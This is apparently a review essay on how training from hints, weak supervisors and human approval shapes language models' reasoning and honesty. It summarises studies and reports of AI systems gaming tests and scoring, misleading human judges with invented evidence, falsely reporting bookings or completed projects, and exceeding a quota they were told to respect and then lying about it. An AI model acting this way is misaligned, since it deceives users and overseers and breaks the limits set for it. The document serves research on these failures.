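A model that followed this formula exactly would write the same mixture of explanations as its own successful attempts, without having to wait for those successes. Attempts can succeed by luck, so on a task beyond the model's reach most of these explanations could be unsound. A prompted model follows the formula loosely at best, so its rationalizations may be better or worse than these.

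A standard statistical correction for learning from samples drawn under different conditions is to weight each text by the probability that the model would write it without the hint, divided by the probability that it would write it with the hint. STaR does not apply this weight. In the example, the weight would average 0.04 for texts with the invented search and would undo its spread. But the derivation from 90² − 7² would also get a low weight if the model rarely found it without the hint, so the correction would remove much of the benefit along with the harm.

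### Keeping only certified reasoning

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the filtering problem in a domain where a program can check each step. The paper's tool, LogicGuide, has the model translate a problem's assumptions into formal statements. Whenever the model marks a step as an inference, the tool restricts that step to deductions that a theorem prover lists as valid. The model can still stop reasoning partway and guess.

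The researchers ran two rounds of STaR's basic loop with LLaMA 13B on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles that often use made-up concepts. Training on all correct answers brought no meaningful improvement without the tool, but with it, accuracy on new puzzles rose from 72% to 80% after one round. When they kept only the answers with fully certified reasoning, accuracy rose as high as 86%, even though this left fewer examples to train on. Both of these runs used the tool, so the difference most likely comes from removing the lucky guesses.

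The tool also changed what models did when no valid deduction remained. In 78% of these cases, models with the tool answered that nothing could be concluded, although none of their worked examples included such an answer. Models without it usually guessed and presented the guess as a logical conclusion. They did this before any training on their own explanations, so that training could at most have reinforced the habit.

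Training on uncertified explanations can sometimes help. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of standardized exam questions. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% when the solutions were written without the certification tool, and to 65% when they were written with it.

These tests measure accuracy, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) used a language model to judge the trained model's explanations. A method that filters out noisy training examples produced explanations that more often supported both the model's own answer and the correct one.

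A small amount of bad reasoning may do little damage. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial reasoning chains with controlled rates of error. The models learned to use their written intermediate steps, so that changing a step changed the answer, only when the error rate was below a critical threshold. The paper proposes that this happens because training favors the simpler rule of working from the last step, as long as that rule is about as accurate as skipping ahead. The threshold for a large model trained on ordinary text is unknown.

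### Explanations without doubt

Showing a model the solution can make it express much less uncertainty. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 problems that it solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. It used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per response without help, and about 9 times when it was shown a complete earlier solution. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per thousand tokens (words or word pieces) also fell by about two thirds.

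They then fine-tuned the model on 800 responses of each kind, all with correct answers.

| Training data | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided | about 12,000 | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with a solution in view | about 2,000 | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a confident style that works only when the solution is available. In a separate experiment, GRPO slightly raised the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and made it express doubt more often, while training it to match a copy of itself that could see the solution cut accuracy by about 40%. Their hint was much larger than STaR's because it included all the reasoning from the earlier solution. When they showed only the short final write-up, responses were nearly as long and hesitant as unaided ones. Showing a model only the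 answer may therefore do less harm than the table suggests.

Training a model to express less doubt can lower its accuracy even if the model never sees an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all five, from 80% to 43.3% in the largest. The test has 30 problems, so the drops in the weaker models amount to only a few problems each. In both experiments, models learned to express less doubt and became less accurate, though neither experiment measured stated confidence.

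Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much an explanation depends on the answer that the model has seen. For each token, they compare the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer in view:

trajectory anchoring = average of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

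Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more continuations become plausible. A high score means the answer influences every step of the text, even if the answer never appears in the text.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in wording between explanation and answer, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5 on a normalized scale. Peng and colleagues compare the effect to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't avoid it. That is only an analogy, but the measurement suggests that we shouldn't judge a rationalization by whether it gives the answer away early. Asking the model to write an abstract outline first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, lowered the anchoring score to 33.3.

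Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on explanations for 100,000 chat queries, written by a larger model that could see the answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70% to 33.3%. They acknowledge that the data contained little comparable mathematics, so the model may have lost skills it wasn't practicing. When a teacher trained on the outline method wrote the explanations for the same kind of data, accuracy fell only to 44.2%, which is better evidence that dependence on the answer caused some of the drop. On ArenaHard, a benchmark closer to the training data, the model trained on ordinary explanations written with the answer visible scored 44.0, compared with 45.2 for a model trained on reasoning written without the answer.

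### Tendencies that survive filtering

STaR deletes the hint but keeps the text that the hint produced. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) did much the same with an instruction. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant treating particular inputs as special cases. The model special-cased inputs in 28% of its solutions. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, used a language model and a manual check to remove those that gamed the tests, and kept 146 honest solutions.

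One copy of the model trained on these solutions with the instruction still in the prompt, and afterwards it gamed tests less often. Another copy, trained with the instruction removed, gamed tests significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a copy trained only on gamed solutions with the instruction left in.

The tendency to game tests probably came in large part from the reasoning text. Half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considers working around the wrong tests and then writes the correct function. The researchers didn't train a copy on the programs alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning text mattered. The data had a similar effect on other OpenAI models. GPT-4o gamed tests more after training. GPT-4.1 and its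 smaller version, which often gamed tests before training, did so less afterward, but still more than when the instruction stayed in the prompt.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* extends this result to reinforcement learning on tasks that a model almost always fails, where desperation would replace the instruction. The copy that kept the instruction is a problem for that argument. As in ordinary RLVR, it learned from attempts under the same prompt that produced them, and training on honest solutions reduced its gaming. The researchers themselves think their mechanism is almost certainly not why current models game tests. Their mechanism more closely matches rationalization, in which the model learns to produce without the hint what it wrote because of the hint.

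### Hints during reinforcement learning

Some developers now add hints to reinforcement learning to get successes on hard problems. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that when the prompt always includes the full worked solution, the model quickly earns high rewards by reading off the answer and writing only a few tokens. It then does poorly on problems without hints. In a simulation, accuracy fell to the chance level of 1% once the hint was removed. The model learns to give no reasons at all, which is the opposite fault to elaborate rationalization.

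The researchers' own method uses hints more sparingly. If every attempt at a problem fails, they show the model a little more of the solution in the next round, and if one succeeds, they show it a little less. They keep a hinted attempt only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones, and fine-tune the model on it without the hint. In the simulation, plain GRPO solved none of the hard problems after three rounds, while this method solved 99.5% of new hard problems after accepting about seven hinted attempts per run. Training directly on the reference solutions, which contained systematic errors, reached 12.8%.

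Phan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with two possible responses, expected training time grows with 1/p under plain GRPO but only with log(1/p) under their method, where p is the initial chance of success. When p falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, while log(1/p) roughly doubles. With Qwen2.5-3B, their method reached an average accuracy of 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. However, the filter checks only the reward, so a hinted attempt with a false derivation can still pass.

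### Proofs found from the end

A rationalization can be a correct derivation that the model couldn't have found without starting from the answer. Mathematicians often work backward in this way from a result they expect to be true, and their proofs are still valid. The gains on addition problems and the new hard problems solved in the simulation both fit this view, since memorized answers and empty justifications wouldn't help with problems the model hasn't seen.

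Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for training on such explanations in *ExPO*. They have the model explain the right answer, then use that explanation as a positive example in reinforcement learning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, this worked better than training on expert solutions. They argue that an update improves the model roughly in proportion to how likely the model already was to write the text, so the model learns more from text in its own style than from an expert's. The argument assumes that updates on different texts barely affect one another. They also report that the explanations contained more correct steps than the model's ordinary attempts.

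For two explanations c₁ and c₂ of the same question q, they prefer c₁ if it makes the right answer a* more probable:

π(a* | q, c₁) > π(a* | q, c₂)

Here π is the probability under the current model. A sound derivation should do well on this test, but so would a text that simply asserts the answer near its end. Requiring the text to be likely without the hint partly guards against this, because a model seldom asserts the right answer to a problem it can't solve. It is less effective against a familiar phrase such as "trying the primes in turn", which is likely in any attempt at factoring.

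In the example of 8,051, asking the model to factor a new number, such as 9,991, would distinguish the explanations. A model that had learned the difference of squares could write 9,991 as 100² − 3² and get 97 × 103. A model that had learned to report a search it never ran could claim to have searched again, but it would not have the factors.

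## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

Answer keys and hints require someone who knows the right answer. If nobody does, the reward has to come from a judge's opinion, and a persuasive wrong answer can then reliably earn a reward.

Training with an exact answer-checker doesn't make an invented lemma more common on average, but training with a fallible judge can. Suppose the judge approves 40% of wrong answers that don't cite the lemma and 65% of those that do. The difference in success rates, a − b, is then 0.25, and larger samples make the pressure toward citing the lemma steadier instead of canceling it. If the judge also approves only 60% of sound but clumsily written answers, training favors wrong answers that cite the lemma over these sound ones. The theorem in favor of outcome rewards then no longer applies, because it assumes that sound reasoning earns the reward more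 often.

Sahil's account of o1's invented links involves a judge of this kind. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about references. Someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and developers who collect human preferences usually skip that expensive step.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A fallible supervisor can still be useful. Burns and colleagues trained large models on a small model's labels and measured how much of the lost accuracy the large models made up:

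performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and a copy of the student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
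|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-way language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two were close in size | Recovers less |
| Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little benefit |

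The last row matters most for reinforcement learning, because reward models are trained on preference labels like these. A strong model trained on preference labels from a weaker supervisor was still fairly poor at picking the better response.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 two-choice questions, its student is right on 70, and they agree on 80, then the student has repeated 25 of the supervisor's 40 errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

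Longer training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on the preference task. However, finding that point requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a training term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, using two models of intermediate size, each labeling data for the next, helped more.

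They also warn that their setup may be too easy. Future models will probably predict human behavior well enough to imitate human errors, whereas these students may have been poor at predicting a small model's errors. The students gave only labels or moves, so the experiment shows how errors spread but not whether a student would invent reasons for them.

### Supervisors close to guessing

Labels that are only slightly better than chance can be enough to train an accurate student if their errors are random. Suppose a supervisor correctly labels 600 of 1,000 similar yes-or-no questions whose true answer is yes. A student that treats the questions alike matches the most labels by always answering yes, so it gets all 1,000 right. If only 500 labels were correct, the student couldn't learn from them which answer is right. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, such as mislabeling every question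 with a double negative, the student can learn to make them too.

The student's existing knowledge therefore matters as much as the supervisor's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on labels that are 70% correct. Based on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the paper argues that the student and supervisor know different things, so the student can combine the supervisor's knowledge with its own.

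In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that a student simply trained on weak labels often did worse than its supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had learned on. Their method learns during training how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It gave more weight to the more accurate ones and beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data, but it needs at least one reliable supervisor.

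There is less evidence about the student's confidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues, mainly from theory, that the student's calibration depends on the supervisor's, and that too much training makes the student rely too heavily on weak labels. For example, if a supervisor assigns 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time, a student that reproduces those labels perfectly will be just as overconfident. The extra term used by Burns and colleagues could add to the problem, since it raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. None of this work measures the confidence a model states in words to a user.

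Some newer methods avoid copying the weak model's answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model with RLVR and then reward a larger one for moving in the same direction:

reward for a token = log(probability after the small model's training ÷ probability before it)

If training raised the small model's probability of writing a token from 10% to 20%, the larger model gets a reward of log 2, about 0.69, for writing that token in the same context. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses the small model's change only to scale the larger model's own RLVR updates, so a checker still grades the larger model's answers. Both methods need a checker for the small model's tasks. With the first method, the larger model could also inherit habits that the small model learned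 from lucky successes on tasks beyond its reach but within the larger model's.

Anthropic reported the largest recovery in April 2026. Two of its researchers spent a week on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked as automated researchers for five more days and raised this to 97% on a chat dataset. The agents were searching for a high score, and Anthropic reports that they also gamed the evaluation in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor with near-chance accuracy would be enough on a new task.

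### Training for human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human ratings. Their models chose between two answers to each question about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for their choice. The models also wrote programs for the APPS benchmark.

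For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

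After training, 35 paid readers judged answers and 10 programming students judged programs. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which model had written what they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Share of human verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
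|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only tasks that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a different mix of questions. With the first reward model, people were wrong more than half the time. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't trying less hard.

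Both the original and the trained model invented evidence for their answers. The original model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while people found the trained model's more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics that persuaded the reader to agree. The paper describes examples of invented evidence without counting them, so it doesn't show that training made them more frequent.

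On programming tasks, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. One of its programs passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

A smaller experiment on 160 of the tasks suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. When the researchers instead trained the models with a perfect reward for correctness, correctness improved and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. On the questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, so readers often marked themselves unsure. The perfect reward did not depend on how convincing an argument was, so it did not push the model to improve its arguments, whether true or false.

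### The failed replication

Later work has cast doubt on the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?*, ran the original code and reproduced the training curves, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

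The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. A model that guessed on these and answered the rest perfectly would score at most about 57%. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the model and the judge, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the original finding depends on details of an unrealistic setup.

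Wen, Zhong and colleagues told the critics that the limits were deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long text either. But the original paper doesn't mention these limits and presents its training as standard practice. The critics agree that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but they object that this experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

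The critics also tested only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators. With the missing text restored, the model could have become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance, and only people reading its arguments could have shown whether it did. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the training on programming.

The experiment's flaws make it more relevant to hopeless tasks, because the model usually couldn't know the answer and the judge couldn't tell whether the model was right. Under those conditions, training produced arguments that misled people who had the whole passage in front of them. The result comes from one small model in an extreme situation, but people worry about that same situation with tasks nobody can check.

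*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a shopping-advice benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements).

### Reporting success after a failure

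*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct example of a model learning to report work it hasn't done. Llama 3 8B helped users book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users, simulated by another language model, couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it and good feedback if the assistant said the booking had succeeded.

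Within a few rounds of training on this feedback, the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it questioned whether the user should travel at all, or asked for more details as though it had not yet tried. Before this training, it was a safety-trained model that rarely behaved this way.

The model could not succeed at the real task here, but it often received rewards. Unlike a plain outcome reward, these users' feedback penalized admitting failure, so the result doesn't show what the model would learn from an exact checker with the same broken tool.

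The researchers also gave the trained models a hidden space to reason in before responding. The models often wrote justifications for whatever behavior the training had rewarded, although the training had included no reasoning text. In this case, rewarding actions alone was enough to distort the reasoning.

### Training solutions that people can check

An exact reward can make a model's work harder to check, even without teaching the model to persuade. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The decline was largest on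 problems the model could not reliably solve.

That last finding links difficulty to poor checking when the answer-checker is perfect. But it comes from sorting one model's test problems by difficulty, so it doesn't show that training on hard problems caused the decline. The texts were also hard to read, which is a different fault from being persuasive.

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller verifier. In each round they first train the verifier to tell solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones. They then train the prover in two roles, which its prompt assigns. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that do. The next verifier trains on solutions from both. Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus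 the average score for its batch:

reward = v, if v is above zero and the solution fits the role

reward = −v, if v is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1, if v is zero or below

The helpful prover is therefore penalized for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler and the verifiers became harder to fool. People judged the correctness of the helpful prover's final solutions about as accurately as they judged the original model's. The helpful prover was substantially more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

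The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but solutions were also hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poor training settings may also explain the failures.

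This method still needs an answer key. The key also marks lucky successes as correct, so a verifier could learn to accept their faulty reasoning. Lucky successes are probably rare in school mathematics, but on problems beyond the prover's reach they could make up much of what the verifier learns to accept.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, continuing each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers retrained on the resulting solutions generally took longer to fool. But in a pilot study, people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions, though the researchers say the study may have had design flaws.

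### Behaving well only where the supervisor can tell

A model might also learn to satisfy its supervisor only on questions the supervisor understands. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises this possibility for weak-to-strong training. A strong student can extend its supervisor's aims to new cases because it knows things the supervisor doesn't. The same knowledge would let it behave differently in those cases without the supervisor noticing.

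A high error rate on questions the supervisor can't answer is not enough to show that the student distinguishes what the supervisor can check, because copying the supervisor's errors produces the same pattern. Suppose a student is wrong on 5% of the questions its supervisor can answer and 40% of those it can't. It may have learned the supervisor's wrong labels, as the students of Burns and colleagues partly did. A better test would be to look for questions where the student gives neither the supervisor's answer nor the right one, but the same model trained on true labels answers correctly. Even then, the student might have generalized badly from its training without distinguishing what the supervisor could check.

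Williams and colleagues provide firmer evidence that training can produce selective behavior. In their simulated therapy setting, only some users would reward harmful encouragement, and the prompt included hints about each user's character. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the others appropriately. Harmful behavior was rarely rewarded overall, but it was reliably rewarded by users the model could recognize. A lucky guess on a task beyond the model's reach comes with no such hint, so the model can't learn when to repeat it.

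What a model represents internally when it misleads people is harder to establish. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. It was nearly perfect (AUROC 99.3%) at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than chance on Wen and Zhong's own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions that such a failure shows only that the probe didn't transfer to a new task. The model may still represent its inventions as false in a way this probe can't detect.

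### Separating a fallible judge from rare success

In the runs that rewarded only convincingness, the model's accuracy on the school problems fell below 20%, although it could already solve many of them. These runs show that a bad judge can make a model less accurate even when the tasks are not beyond its reach.

A judge that often approves wrong answers makes rewards common even on tasks the model almost always fails. Suppose a model is right in 1% of its attempts, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge approves 40.5% of attempts, and only about one in 45 of those is right. In a group of 64 attempts, GRPO would typically reinforce about 26, with a combined weight of about 31, compared with 7.9 for a lone success under an exact checker. The task would have contributed little to training with an exact checker, but with this judge it has nearly the greatest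 influence a task can have.

This also makes the usual filter for hard tasks useless. A developer who drops tasks with a pass rate near zero would keep this one, since its pass rate resembles that of a medium-difficulty task.

The experiments on shortened passages changed two things together. Shortening the model's passage makes the question impossible to answer, and withholding the full passage from the judge makes the judge unreliable. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems together and then restored both together, so their results can't separate the two effects. Four training runs could separate them by giving the full passage to both the model and the judge, to neither, to the model alone, or to the judge alone. The questions would need open-ended answers, because with two options a guess succeeds half the time and success is never rare. If rare success is enough to train confabulation,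 invented evidence should become more common when only the judge has the full passage. If training confabulation requires a fallible judge, invented evidence should increase only in the runs where the judge lacks the full passage.

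## What released models do when they cannot complete a task

Researchers could carry out those four training runs on a small open model. Outsiders see only the finished version of a released model, so they have to infer the effects of training from what it does when a task is too hard. GPT-5 and other leading models reach some right answers through faulty reasoning, but most observations of released models concern abstention and false reports of the model's own work.

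### Invented references in o1

OpenAI (2024) made an early attempt to count such cases in the system card for o1-preview, the safety document it published with the model. It wrote about 100,000 synthetic prompts and used GPT-4o to check the reasoning text and final answer of each response for cases where o1-preview knowingly gave wrong information or left out something crucial. In December 2024, OpenAI reported the same check on the full version of o1.

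| GPT-4o's verdict | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind of deception | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Intentional hallucination | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 (0.18%) | – |
| Overconfident answer | 18 (0.02%) | – |
| Invented policy | – | 91 (0.09%) |
| Other | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

"Intentional" means the reasoning text contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. Most of these cases involved requests for articles, books or websites that the model couldn't look up. In the published example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references, and o1-preview supplied twelve that, according to OpenAI, did not exist.

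One of the 18 overconfident answers is closer to the original worry about guessing. A user asked for a word that fitted six hints, each tied to a different publication. In its reasoning text, o1-preview picked "Magic", listed "Battle" and "Hope" as alternatives, wrote that it couldn't be sure, and considered telling the user to check. The answer gave "Magic" with no caveat and supported it with a claim about one of the publications, which the model had no way of checking.

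The percentages don't show how often o1-preview invented references when asked for them. If 1% of the prompts had requested sources that the model couldn't look up, and all 389 intentional hallucinations came from those, the rate would be 38%. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts made such requests. GPT-4o may also have missed cases, because it could recognize an invention as intentional only if the reasoning text showed that it was. It classified 92% of a small validation set correctly, but it can't have wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary responses here, because it flagged less than 1% of all responses.

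Still, OpenAI used the same monitor and the same number of prompts both times, so the ninefold fall in intentional hallucinations is probably real. o1 also abstained more often than o1-preview on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions ask about something the text does not answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time, o1-preview 63%, and o1 96%. OpenAI trained both o1 models with large-scale reinforcement learning, so that kind of training does not by itself prevent a model from abstaining.

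### More answers and more errors in o3

The next models, o3 and o4-mini, moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for them gives the rates of correct and hallucinated answers on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts about people. These rates don't add up to 100%, so the remainder is presumably the share of questions that the model left unanswered. The last two columns of the table depend on that interpretation.

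| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Unanswered | Errors among the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| o1, December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

Compared with the April figures for o1, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions. It got 12 points more right and 17 points more wrong, so most of the extra answers were wrong. OpenAI similarly attributes the result to o3 making more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but says the cause needs more research. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

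One would expect this of a model that training had discouraged from abstaining. But across these models, more reinforcement learning doesn't always go with less abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the same subtraction suggests that GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, left 1% unanswered, while the first reasoning models left more (14% for o1-preview and 9% for o1) and o3 left almost none.

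### Actions that o3 never took

A false claim to have run a program is harder to excuse as an honest mistake than a wrong birthday. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and reported in April 2025 that in 71 transcripts the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop, which it doesn't have. That count doesn't show how often the model makes such claims in ordinary use. Transluce also found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made false claims of this kind more often than its GPT-series models.

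Apollo Research found an agent falsely reporting how it had completed a task it could not do as instructed. In the test, which OpenAI summarizes in the same system card, the agent had 100 computing credits for an urgent training job that needed more, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and ran the job. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent replied that it had stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success. Apollo's prompts push the model strongly toward a goal, so the test shows that o3 and o4-mini can behave this way but doesn't measure how often they do.

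METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of task attempts. But on one task, which asked the model to make a program run faster, o3 succeeded in tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run.

### Overstated work in 2026

By 2026, developers were giving models projects that take hours or days, and their false reports were about whole projects. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April, one researcher describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, where the agents often ran without human involvement.

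On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported that it had finished. It was most likely to skip the harder parts, where a program couldn't easily check the result. Its closing messages listed everything it had done and left out or played down the rest. In one case, a script it ran to set up new computers printed errors, and the model reported only that the job was done.

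Another task was to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. Opus 4.5 wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked whether it had converted the program, it replied that it hadn't.

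The researcher then let the agent stop only after it wrote a sentence confirming that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. The model sometimes wrote this sentence when it wasn't true. On some very hard tasks without a clean automatic grader, Opus 4.6 cheated in well over half the attempts, and its write-ups misled other copies of the model that reviewed the work.

The researcher acknowledges that these are impressions from unusual use. Someone closely supervising ordinary programming would probably see fewer such cases. The researcher also can't always tell a misleading report from an honest misjudgment.

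*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method, then compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol apparently copied earlier methods, and achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

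Both models then reran almost identical training and reported the better scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 points above the mean, so even a useless method can seem to work. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

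The write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, but they described in detail mechanisms that had hardly any effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just incoherent. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human method in its training data. It got the best score by partly rebuilding that method. Its report didn't name the method, although the model had searched the code for the method's abbreviation.

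In another 2026 test, agents worked on research questions from papers that were not yet public. According to R&D World, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the work again. The agent could check its remaining time and budget at any moment.

### Fewer failures or more honest ones

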